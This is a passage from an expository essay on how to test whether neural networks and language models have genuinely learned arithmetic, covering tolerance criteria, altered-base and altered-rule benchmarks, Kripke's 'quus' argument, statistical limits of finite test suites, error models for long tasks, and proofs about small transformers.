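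Exact match doesn't work for networks that output a real number, because even a very good one will give 7.0000003 instead of 7. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, faced this problem with the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, a network component designed to learn exact operations. Researchers had been comparing models by the average squared error of a single training run, but nobody could say how small the error had to be to show that the network had learned the operation.

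In their task, the network receives 100 numbers, adds up two overlapping groups of them, and then adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides the two sums. It trains on numbers between 1 and 2, and the test uses numbers between 2 and 6. A run succeeds if

error of the network < error of a nearly perfect solution,

where both errors are average squared errors on the test range. The nearly perfect solution performs the final operation exactly, but the weights it uses to form the two sums are off by 10^-5.

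Madsen and Johansen repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and reported the share of runs that succeeded. The full unit succeeded in 14% of runs on addition and in none on multiplication or division. An ordinary linear network succeeded in every run on addition, and the best unit for multiplication succeeded in 31%. Averaging the error over all runs would have hidden these success rates, because a few failed runs can dominate the average.

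The criterion still allows small errors. If all the weights are off in the same direction, the nearly perfect solution is wrong by about 0.008 on a typical sum of 200, or 0.004%. Float drift is far too small to matter at that level. But because the errors are squared, the criterion is strict about rare large ones. On the addition task, a network that was wrong by 1 on one question out of 10,000 would fail, though it would score 99.99% by exact match.

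*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) found no standard way to measure how well these modules handle numbers outside their training range. Work on language models now mostly uses exact match, since these models write out digits. For networks that output a single value, Zhou and colleagues round the prediction before comparing it with the answer, which allows an error of just under half a unit in the last place. This is the largest tolerance that still rejects every off-by-one answer.

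## Small changes to the rule itself

Most of the near misses so far change a number and keep the rule fixed. An evaluator can also change the rule, as in the earlier example of 27 + 35 in base 9. A network that still applies the familiar rule then gives a wrong answer that the evaluator can predict.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the answer is 100, because the units (7 + 2 = 9) and the tens (2 + 6 + 1 = 9) both carry. Networks with different faults can give different wrong answers to the base-9 problem.

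| Answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 | How a network could get it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Adds correctly in base 9 |
| 89 | Ignores the change and adds in base 10 |
| 80 | Adds each column in base 9 but drops the carries |
| 81 | Converts both numbers to base 10 (25 + 56 = 81) and forgets to convert back |
| 108 | Adds in base 10, then writes the result, 89, in base 9 |

The evaluator should therefore keep the wrong answers as well as the score. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites 10,000 maths questions in base 9 without stating the base, and rejects any answer with an invalid digit, such as the 9 in 89. That is fine for scoring, but a 9 in the answer is a very clear sign that the model has added in base 10.

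About 24% of random sums of two-digit base-9 numbers have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, such as 42 + 43. Unless the evaluator leaves these sums out, a model that ignores the base and adds in base 10 will get about 24% of the answers right.

### Two tests from 2023

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with (7/5)x + 31, which is about equally hard to calculate but has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% right with the first formula and none with the second. Because the same inputs give different outputs under the two formulas, a second test matched the outputs instead. On that test, GPT-4 scored 44% with the first formula and 0% with the second, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

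The example that McCoy and colleagues print doesn't fit the explanation that GPT-4 was applying the Celsius formula out of habit. For x = 328, the rare formula gives 490.2 and the Celsius formula gives 622.4, but GPT-4 answered 457.6. That is close to 459.2, which is 7/5 of 328 before adding 31. Web pages often give temperatures in both units, so GPT-4 may have memorised a table of conversions and been poor at this kind of calculation in general. One example can't settle this, but it shows why it is useful to examine the wrong answers.

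In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They expected a model with a general method of addition to do about equally well in every base. To check that a model understood the base, they also asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28. The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

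| Base | Sums right | Sums right after 16 worked examples | Next number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to 10. Familiarity mattered more than closeness, so a small change to a rule isn't necessarily easy for a model.

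Misunderstanding the base explains little of GPT-4's drop. If it had handled each column of a sum as reliably as it found the next number in base 9, it would have got roughly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the sums right, about twice its actual score. Misunderstanding is a serious possibility for Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which found the next number in base 9 only 47.5% of the time. Without step-by-step working, it got 0.2% of base-9 sums right. This suggests that Wu and colleagues left out sums with the same answer in base 9 and base 10, since a model that ignored the base would otherwise have scored much higher.

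Wu and colleagues also tested longer sums. When the numbers being added went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They interpreted the slower decline in base 10 as an effect of memorisation. But this is weak evidence, because a model that had memorised nothing could also decline more slowly in base 10. If it got 99% of columns right in base 10 and 62% in base 9, its accuracy would fall from 98% to 96% in base 10 and from 38% to 15% in base 9.

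The worked examples seem more informative. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, which could not have happened if the model had only a memorised table of base-10 sums. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained even then. GPT-4 evidently had some ability to carry at a different number but often didn't use it, which is close to their conclusion that general reasoning and recall can exist together in one model.

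### Later reasoning models

Both tests used models that are now several generations old. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the earlier work with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including the two formulas, and used about as many tokens on one formula as on the other.

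They warn that the tasks may have become too easy to show a difference. When they made word sorting and cipher decoding harder, o1-preview again did better on the common versions. They did not make the formulas harder, so their results don't show whether the same is true of arithmetic. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number puzzle, whatever its base, but the test had only ten puzzles, with five attempts at each.

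A model may pass without having adapted its method of addition. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives Wu and colleagues' addition prompt to newer models and prints a response to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converted the numbers to 48 and 35, added them in base 10 to get 83, and converted this back to 146. It then also added the columns directly in base 7. The conversion is valid, but a model that relies on it is still using its ordinary addition, as with renamed digits, so the altered rule mostly tests conversion.

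Responses like this can also cause grading errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 on numbers of one to ten digits. If its base-7 grader can't find a properly formatted answer, it takes the last string of digits in the reply, so a correct reply that ended "146 in base-7, which is 83 in base-10" would be graded as 10.

### Nine altered rules

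*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that generates new items each time it runs. It takes calculations from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and applies one of nine changes. A random seed determines the calculations, the details of the change (such as which constant to add) and any worked examples. Other evaluators can reproduce a test from its seed, or use a new seed if the old items have leaked into training data.

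| Change | What happens to 123 + 10 = 133 |
|---|---|
| Swap operation symbols | + means ×, so the answer is 1230 |
| Swap two digits, here 1 and 2 | 213 + 20 = 233, which becomes 133 |
| Reverse the digits | 321 + 1 = 322, which becomes 223 |
| Rotate the digits | 312 + 1 = 313, which becomes 331 |
| Add a constant, here 5 | 138 |
| Negate the result | −133 |
| Take a remainder, here modulo 11 | 1 |
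| Replace the first number with a cosine | cos 60° + 10 = 10.5 |
| Write the result in another base, here 8 | 205 |

The digit-swap example happens to give 133, the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. About 20% of the test items have this flaw. Without the rule or any examples, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B all scored 19.8%, which is what a model would score by doing ordinary arithmetic on every item.

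O'Brien and colleagues tested models with examples alone, so that the model had to work out the rule, and with examples plus a statement of the rule.

| Model | 512 examples, no stated rule | Stated rule, no examples | Stated rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

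Most models did better with one sentence stating the rule than with 512 examples of it. Items that can be answered correctly with ordinary arithmetic also inflate the scores. If GPT-4o-mini got all of those right, its score of 47.2% corresponds to about 34% on the remaining items, where the changed rule gives a different answer.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers into reversions, which match ordinary arithmetic, and new errors, which match neither ordinary arithmetic nor the altered rule. As the number of examples grew, reversions generally became rarer and new errors more common, as the model shifted from using ordinary arithmetic to misapplying the altered rule. Swapping and reversing digits still produced many reversions after 512 examples.

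At least one of the stated rules is ambiguous. For a change of base, the hint is "The numeral system was changed to base 8." This could reasonably mean that all the numbers are in base 8, and then 123 + 10 is 133, because no column reaches 8. The expected answer is 205, so the test would count 133 as a reversion to ordinary arithmetic. The prompt also tells the model to answer only in "decimal numbers". The wording may be part of the reason Qwen2.5-72B did poorly on this change. Examples would clarify the hint, which may also be why they helped GPT-5 even when it already had the rule.

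Training on the altered rules did little to help Qwen2.5-7B work out new ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on eight of the nine changes and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose 31.3 percentage points when the remaining change was negation, but fell 25.5 points when it was swapping digits.

### Invented rules with a control

A prompt that states a rule tests reading comprehension as well as arithmetic. In *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) avoid this by fine-tuning small language models on examples of an invented rule, with no instruction.

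The toolkit uses the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. It trains a model on the correct answers, then trains a copy on 57 of the sums with answers invented by a rule, and tests the copy on the other 24. One rule adds 18 to the correct answer, so 5 + 3 becomes 26. The largest correct answer is 18, so none of this rule's answers matches a correct answer to any of the 81 sums. Another rule adds 3.

For each rule, the toolkit trains a second copy of the model as a control. For "plus 3", the control's answers are each sum plus 1, 2 or 3, chosen at random once and then kept fixed. The model can memorise these answers for the 57 training sums, but it can't work out the other 24 from them. If it learns only that answers are slightly too high, and adds 1, 2 or 3 to each new sum, it will still get about 8 of the 24 right by luck. A score of 8 under the real rule would therefore be no evidence of learning,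 although it looks much better than zero. The random-answer control that Maltoni and Ferrara used in 2023 would not show this, because its answers have no connection to the sum.

The control for "plus 18" is less well matched. Marques and colleagues describe it as having the same range of answers as the rule, but it adds any number from 1 to 18. Its answers therefore run from 3 to 36, while the rule's run from 20 to 36. A model that had learned only the range would have fewer answers to choose from under the rule than under the control. Shuffling the rule's answers among the sums would avoid this difference.

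The toolkit's third rule adds 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 becomes 26 and 3 + 5 becomes 17. The toolkit includes this rule because a model can follow "plus 18" by doing ordinary addition and then adding a constant. Ordinary addition gives 8 for both 5 + 3 and 3 + 5, so a model can only tell them apart by using the order of the numbers.

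A model that always added 18 would get 45 of the 81 sums (56%) right. The toolkit therefore scores each case separately and records how much the model added. Doubles such as 5 + 5 are the near misses for this rule, because only they show whether the model has learned "at least as large" or "larger". Only nine of the 81 sums are doubles, so a random set of 24 contains about three.

The manual deliberately reports no findings, but it prints charts and a log from one run of Pythia-410m to illustrate the format, and these contain two hints. The training error fell almost to zero for the controls as well as for the rules, so fitting the training answers is not evidence that the model found a rule. On the 24 unseen sums, ±9 was the smallest band around the third rule's answers that held 90% of the model's answers. At least three answers were therefore off by 9 or more, and 9 is the error a model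 makes when it picks the wrong one of the two amounts. A single run can't show how often this happens, and even a perfect 24 out of 24 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

### The same rule with new numbers

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, kept the rule and changed the numbers instead. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. A language model extracts the formula and proposes new numbers, then ordinary code calculates the new answer and edits the text.

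Barker and colleagues started from questions that GPT-OSS-120B had answered correctly, and used the same new versions to test three models.

| Model | Original GSM8K questions right | New versions right | Reported drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 |

On two sets of shorter and simpler word problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, the drops were between 0 and 3.4 points.

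The GSM8K drops are probably smaller than they look, because they are all measured from 100%. GPT-OSS-120B had solved every original question in this group, but the other models had not. Gemma4 solved 1,627 originals, so it can have solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS-120B solved. If the questions in the final test were typical of those 1,885, Gemma4 dropped by at most about 12 points and DeepSeek-R1 by at most about 7. The final questions may have been easier than average, which would make the real drops larger than these estimates. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, 100% is too high a baseline, because a model that makes occasional random slips won't repeat a perfect score. Asking it the original questions a second time would give a fairer one.

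The small drops on the simpler sets suggest that new numbers alone cause these models little trouble. GSM8K questions are longer and more varied, which makes them harder to solve and to edit correctly. Only 39% of them passed the automatic checks, compared with 94% and 96% in the simpler sets, so any faulty items that remain are probably concentrated in GSM8K. To check whether a model recalled an original question, an evaluator can count how often it gives the old answer. A reply of 72 to the new question about Natalia would suggest recall, while 35 would look like an ordinary mistake.

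### Instructions and habit

Altered rules test more than arithmetic. A model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9 may have misread the instruction, or understood it and slipped back into base 10. A fair test therefore needs controls that isolate these causes. Wu and colleagues accept that people may also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short, but expect them to manage with enough time.

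| Possible cause of failure | Control |
|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the rule | Ask something simpler that depends on it, such as which number follows 28 in base 9 |
| Any long instruction lowers accuracy | Describe ordinary base-10 addition in the same format and ask for 27 + 62 |
| The plus sign triggers ordinary addition | Give the altered rule a new symbol, such as 27 # 62 |
| The model converts between bases and makes a mistake | Test the conversions and 25 + 56 separately |
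| The model expects every answer to change | Include some sums with the same answer under both rules, such as 42 + 43, and score them separately |

The new symbol is the most direct test of habit. If a model gets 27 # 62 right and 27 + 62 wrong under the same stated rule, it can carry out the rule, but the familiar sign interferes. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) found that models were as accurate with newly named logical operators as with familiar ones when they had enough room to write out their reasoning. That result concerns logic, but it suggests that novelty alone need not cause errors.

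The last control in the table checks for the opposite mistake, which is changing an answer that should stay the same. When MatheMagic rotated digits, many numbers stayed the same (rotating 52 by two places gives 52), and Qwen2.5-72B did worse when the prompt included the rule than when it contained only examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model told about a new rule may force a change where none is needed.

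If a model passes all these controls but still can't add reliably in base 9, the most likely remaining explanation is that its method of addition works only in base 10. This limits how general the method is, but it doesn't make the method a shortcut for ordinary addition. For example, a program that always carries at 10 gets every ordinary sum right, even though it fails every base-9 sum with a carry.

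## What passing or failing a suite shows

Suppose a network gets every item in a near-miss suite for addition right. An evaluator who concludes that it has learned to add is relying on three premises:

1. Every plausible rival rule gets at least one item in the suite wrong.
2. The network did not see the items in training.
3. The network behaves on other inputs as it does on the items in the suite.

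If all three are true, addition is the only candidate left.

### Quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known reason for doubting that examples can single out addition, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagines somebody who has never added a number as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition of his rival rule, "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

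Every sum this person has done fits both addition and quus. The two rules give different answers for sums such as 68 + 57, which is 125 under addition and 5 under quus.

Kripke asks whether any fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus all along. An evaluator has the easier question of what function a network computes. The network's weights already determine its response to 68 + 57, and anyone can run it to see the answer. But a correct answer eliminates only one version of quus. If the largest number in a suite has 20 digits, a version that departs from addition at 21 digits passes every item. No suite can exclude every version, because the threshold can always be higher, so the first premise has to be limited to plausible rivals.

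Some thresholds are plausible, such as the length of the training numbers or the carry length at which Price and colleagues' Neural GPUs failed. A threshold beyond any input the network can read makes no difference. If a network accepts only numbers of up to ten digits, "it can add" can only mean that it can add those numbers.

One reply to Kripke is that addition is simpler than quadding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes David Lewis as calling quadding "worse by a disjunction", meaning that it needs an extra "or else". Critics object that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. That objection doesn't apply to an evaluator, who is an outsider and has to compare hypotheses anyway.

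The harder problem for an evaluator is that a rule can be simple to state and hard for a network to learn. The program that looks only two columns to the right sounds like addition with an odd exception, but it requires less computation than real addition. Training also produced the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found, though they would be a strange way for a person to add.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* applies Kripke's argument to language models. On this argument, any finite record of past use fits endlessly many quus-like rules, so a model based only on such a record can't capture what an expression means. As a claim about behaviour, this is incomplete, because the network's design, its training procedure and chance also affect how it continues from the examples. The evidence for chance is that some of Price and colleagues' networks carried much farther than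 others after the same kind of training.

### Limits on the network and a look inside it

A network's size can rule out some rival explanations for a pass. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent built a transformer with five parameters that adds ten-digit numbers. The transformer got all 10,010 AdderBoard problems right on each of three seeds. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the five hold 160 bits. Specifying one pair of ten-digit numbers takes about 66 bits, so the parameters have room for at most two arbitrary exceptions to the addition rule.

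A network can have systematic exceptions to a rule without storing each one in its weights. For example, the small networks in Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment could fail whenever enough adjacent columns summed to 9.

A network's architecture can also prevent it from learning the target rule. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) examined a one-layer adder that was about 99% accurate. The adder answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001 because it could not pass a carry through two columns. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that more examples with long carries made training faster but did not reduce the final error. Extra attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that greatly reduced the error had two layers with three heads.

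Inspecting a network's internals can rule out alternative rules that the network is large enough to implement. In the five-parameter adder, one attention head reads the current pair of digits, and the other reads the previous pair and the digit just written. These are enough to find the carry when a network writes its answer from right to left. For example, if the previous pair was 4 and 5 and the network wrote 0, that position must have received a carry and produced another. The same step works however many positions the carry has passed through, so the network should handle long carry chains as well as short ones.

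If somebody says that they add by counting two heaps of marbles together, Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" they may have meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. Similarly, if researchers label part of a network a "carry detector" after trying it on a few hundred sums, the label may be wrong for other sums. They can remove the doubt if the part has few enough possible inputs to check them all. For example, a part that reads only one pair of digits has 100 possible inputs.

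### New questions made of old steps

The second premise is easy to defend for long numbers. There are 10 billion possible addition problems with two five-digit numbers. Quirke and colleagues trained each of their networks on 1 to 4 million examples, at most 0.04% of them, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorising whole sums.

A new question may contain only familiar steps. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) demonstrates this with a program that stores the single-column steps in its training sums and uses them to answer new sums. Shintani divided the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 into training and test sets in several ways. A second version of the program could also use the rule that a + b equals b + a.

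| What the training set leaves out | Stored steps only | Stored steps in either order |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the sums | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain tens digits with a carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Long carries | 0% | 0% |
| One order of certain sums | 9.1% | 100% |

Shintani goes a little too far in concluding that a random test set is not informative once the training set contains every step. A program that has all 200 steps and passes the carries correctly is doing column addition, so its perfect score on the random test is deserved. But the random test can't show whether a network could work out a step it had never seen. Hu and colleagues tested that ability by removing squares of sums from training.

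Every single-column step almost certainly appears many times in a large language model's training data, so a test item can be new to the model only in how it combines those steps.

### No failures in n tests

The third premise goes from a sample to everything outside it. If a network fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is

(1 − p)^n.

If a network fails on a fraction p of possible test cases, the probability that it passes n independently drawn tests is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

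The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test items. If a network passes all 10,000 random sums in a test, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so it could still fail on every sum of a rarer kind. Quirke and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit sums have the longest carries. A test of 10,000 random sums has roughly a 5% chance of containing none of them.

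The standard of success was fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. A network that failed every sum in which a carry crosses six or more columns, but no others, would still meet this standard on random ten-digit sums, because a million of them contain only about two such cases.

An evaluator should sample each rare kind of sum separately. If a network correctly answers 1,000 randomly generated sums in which a carry crosses six columns, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the network's failure rate on such sums is at most about 0.3%, or 3/n for n sums. When many kinds are tested, there is a good chance that at least one of these limits is wrong. To be 95% confident of 20 limits at once, the evaluator should use about 6/n for each.

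The items must also be independent. Sixteen copies of 9999 + 1 amount to one test, and sixteen sums that differ only in digits that don't affect the network's output amount to little more than one.

Even a very large sample of tests can't rule out a small error rate, whereas a network that always applied the rule would make no errors. At most, a pass supports the conclusion that the network's answers rarely or never differ from the correct sums on the kinds of input tested, and that it isn't using any of the rival methods the suite excludes.

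### From a failure to a missing rule

The argument from a failure is that a network that had the rule would not get the item wrong, so a network that does get it wrong lacks the rule. One confirmed error is enough to prove this if "having the rule" means always giving the right answer, but by that standard no person has the rule for addition, because everyone sometimes makes mistakes when adding.

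People forget to carry in long sums, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such lapses don't cast doubt on whether they mean addition by the plus sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which Smith systematically gets carries wrong and answers 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say that she is adding badly, but her answers also fit a different rule perfectly, addition without carrying. Her answers alone can't show which description is right.

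The philosopher Jared Warren suggests looking at what a person does in normal conditions, such as when she isn't drunk or exhausted. On his account, she means addition if she then gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. This test is hard to apply to networks, because it isn't clear what would count as exhaustion in a network, and because a program that looked only eight columns ahead for carries would pass any practical version of the test on random sums.

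Researchers are similarly divided about language models. Some, such as Nikankin and colleagues, attribute arithmetic errors to the partial heuristics a model uses instead of an algorithm. Others attribute them to occasional errors in carrying out a sound method.

### A model of slips

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turn the second view into a formula. It covers tasks that have one right answer and repeat a simple step many times, such as adding long numbers. They make four assumptions:

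1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a much smaller transformer whose parameters are slightly different from those of a perfect one.
2. The differences cause an error in the internal vector that determines the next token. The model still picks the right token unless the size of the error exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The largest error during an answer has q independent components, E₁ to E_q, each of which follows a bell curve centred on zero.
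4. The standard deviation of each component is σc, where c is the length of the task.

The accuracy is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold:

a = P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²).

This depends on only two numbers besides the length. One is q, which Raju and Netrapalli interpret as the number of plausible ways to go wrong. The other is the noise rate r = qσ²/τ². When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

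a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The fourth assumption comes from how attention works. A model needs only two digits and a carry to add one column, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, and longer numbers have more of them. Because there are only ten different digits, the resulting errors tend to be in the same direction and accumulate.

The table compares this formula with a constant chance of error at each step. It uses q = 2 and r = 0.0001 for illustration, and matches the two at a length of 100.

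| Length of the task | Accumulating noise | Constant chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Accumulating noise leaves accuracy almost perfect at first and then reduces it quickly. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent chance of error doesn't fit their data well. The poor fit is also evidence against simple shortcuts such as limited lookahead, which fail at a roughly constant rate per column on random sums. Independent error did fit many of the close-carry mistakes that Bie and colleagues studied, but those models gave only the answer, while Raju and Netrapalli's models reasoned at length before answering.

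They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it
- finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list
- moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
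- adding binary numbers
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of different lengths

The formula fitted almost every combination of model and task. For the non-adjacent sums and the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a complete method, and accuracy still fell with task length as the formula predicted. Because the lack of a method can't explain these failures, Raju and Netrapalli reject the suggestion that reasoning itself collapses on long tasks.

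The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at all on ordinary decimal addition, where accuracy changed erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and process them in a fixed way. With this prompt, the formula fit all three models.

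That result partly supports both views. Gemini 2.5 Pro could carry out column addition with only occasional mistakes, but it apparently didn't stick to one method when simply asked to add. The result also weakens the third premise of the argument from a pass, because a model that changes its method depending on the length of the numbers may do well at 20 digits and badly at 30.

Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce the noise. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so 4172 would become 4x³ + x² + 7x + 2, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then scored higher than it had before, and higher than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels add no facts about multiplication, so this supports the idea that the model had been losing track of digits. But the new prompt also changed the steps of the calculation, which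 may account for some of the improvement.

The evidence for the details of the formula is weaker. If the errors are not all in the same direction, the standard deviation should grow with the square root of the length, and that version fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer their own version because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret. But for repeated multiplying and adding, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro. It is hard to see why the number of plausible mistakes would differ so much on the same task.

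A bigger limitation is that the formula predicts only how often a model is right at each length, not which sums it gets wrong or what it answers instead.

### Which errors favour which view

The wrong answers themselves can help to decide between slips and a missing rule.

| What the evaluator examines | Favours slips | Favours a missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Variants with different digits but the same column sums | The model gets most of them right | The model gets nearly all of them wrong |
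| Which items fail | Mostly long ones, of every kind | One kind, even when the sums are short |
| The wrong answers | Scattered, with no common cause | The answers that a particular rival gives |
| Accuracy as the carry chain grows | Falls gradually | Drops sharply at a certain length |
| Clearer labels or more room for working | Errors become much rarer | The same errors remain |

Repeating the identical question is of limited use because a model set to choose its most likely token will normally repeat its answer, even if the error was a slip that depended on irrelevant digits. A person who forgot a carry in 4999 + 5001 would probably get the sum right on a second try. The variants in the first row give a network a comparable second try by changing the irrelevant details.

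No single row is decisive. A model that combines many heuristics can also produce scattered errors, because different heuristics fail on different sums. If a model estimates the carry as a noisy quantity, as Wen and colleagues propose, its errors will cluster around sums close to the threshold for carrying, even though each error is partly random.

### One score, several faults

When a network lacks all or part of a rule, its score may not show which part is missing. Shintani trained very small GPT-style transformers on all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, padded with zeros, as in 49+07=056. This training set contains every single-column step, yet the networks could not add three-digit numbers. He looked for the cause, added training examples to fix it, and then examined what still failed.

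The first fault was that the basic network depended on the layout of the sums. It got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but fewer than 0.1% when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on these padded sums to 44%. Three other ways of encoding the digits' positions, meant to help with place value, left it at or near zero.

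The networks still failed on real three-digit sums because of the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit in training was always 0 or 1, and it was 1 exactly when the tens column carried. The networks had apparently learned to use that digit only to record the carry. For 241 + 320, that rule gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5. The rule is a real counterpart of quus, since it fits every training example.

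Shintani then added examples that target the hundreds digit. A control network received the same amount of extra data, but only repeats of sums already in its training data. The table gives the results for three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds.

| Extra training data | Whole answer right | First two digits right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.02% |
| Familiar sums | 0% | 0.1% |
| Examples that target the hundreds digit | 3.3% | 68.9% |

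The repair fixed the first two digits (the thousands and hundreds) in most sums, but the last two digits were both right in only 4.8% of the answers that began correctly. Somebody who saw only the scores for whole answers would therefore conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

Shintani next compared several kinds of further training on networks that already had the carry repair. Training on examples that taught the last two digits together with the correct first two raised accuracy on these sums to 54.1%, compared with 31.0% for a control. Networks trained on the last two digits alone reached 39.6%, and those trained on the first two alone reached 32.6%. The networks therefore had particular trouble joining the two halves of an answer.

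A larger network did better still. When it got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only wrong digit at least 95% of the time. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did. Training aimed at this pattern raised accuracy on sums with a four-digit answer from 66.4% to 82.2%.

A score near zero on three-digit addition had therefore hidden at least four faults, and the first had nothing to do with carrying. The networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and Shintani did not trace the faults to particular weights. The order in which the faults appeared may also depend partly on the order of the repairs. Still, the control networks are good evidence that the repairs worked because of the content of the added examples, not just their number.

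### Testing every input

An evaluator can easily test every possible input when there are few of them, as with the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 or the 12,769 sums modulo 113. Testing them all gives an exact failure rate, with no 3/n margin, and a perfect score rules out every version of quus that differs from addition within that range.

A perfect score on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 doesn't show whether the network can add larger numbers. It also doesn't show how the network gets its answers, because a memorised table of the sums would score just as well. Testing every sum soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and testing them all at a million sums per second would take about 3 million years.

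### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover every input without running the network on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 one-layer transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They found that the attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and that the networks copy the number that gets the most attention.

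Gross and colleagues used this explanation to calculate, from each network's weights, a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. They compared three main approaches.

| Approach | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
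| Simplify further and assume the worst about the rest | About 2 million | 70.2% |

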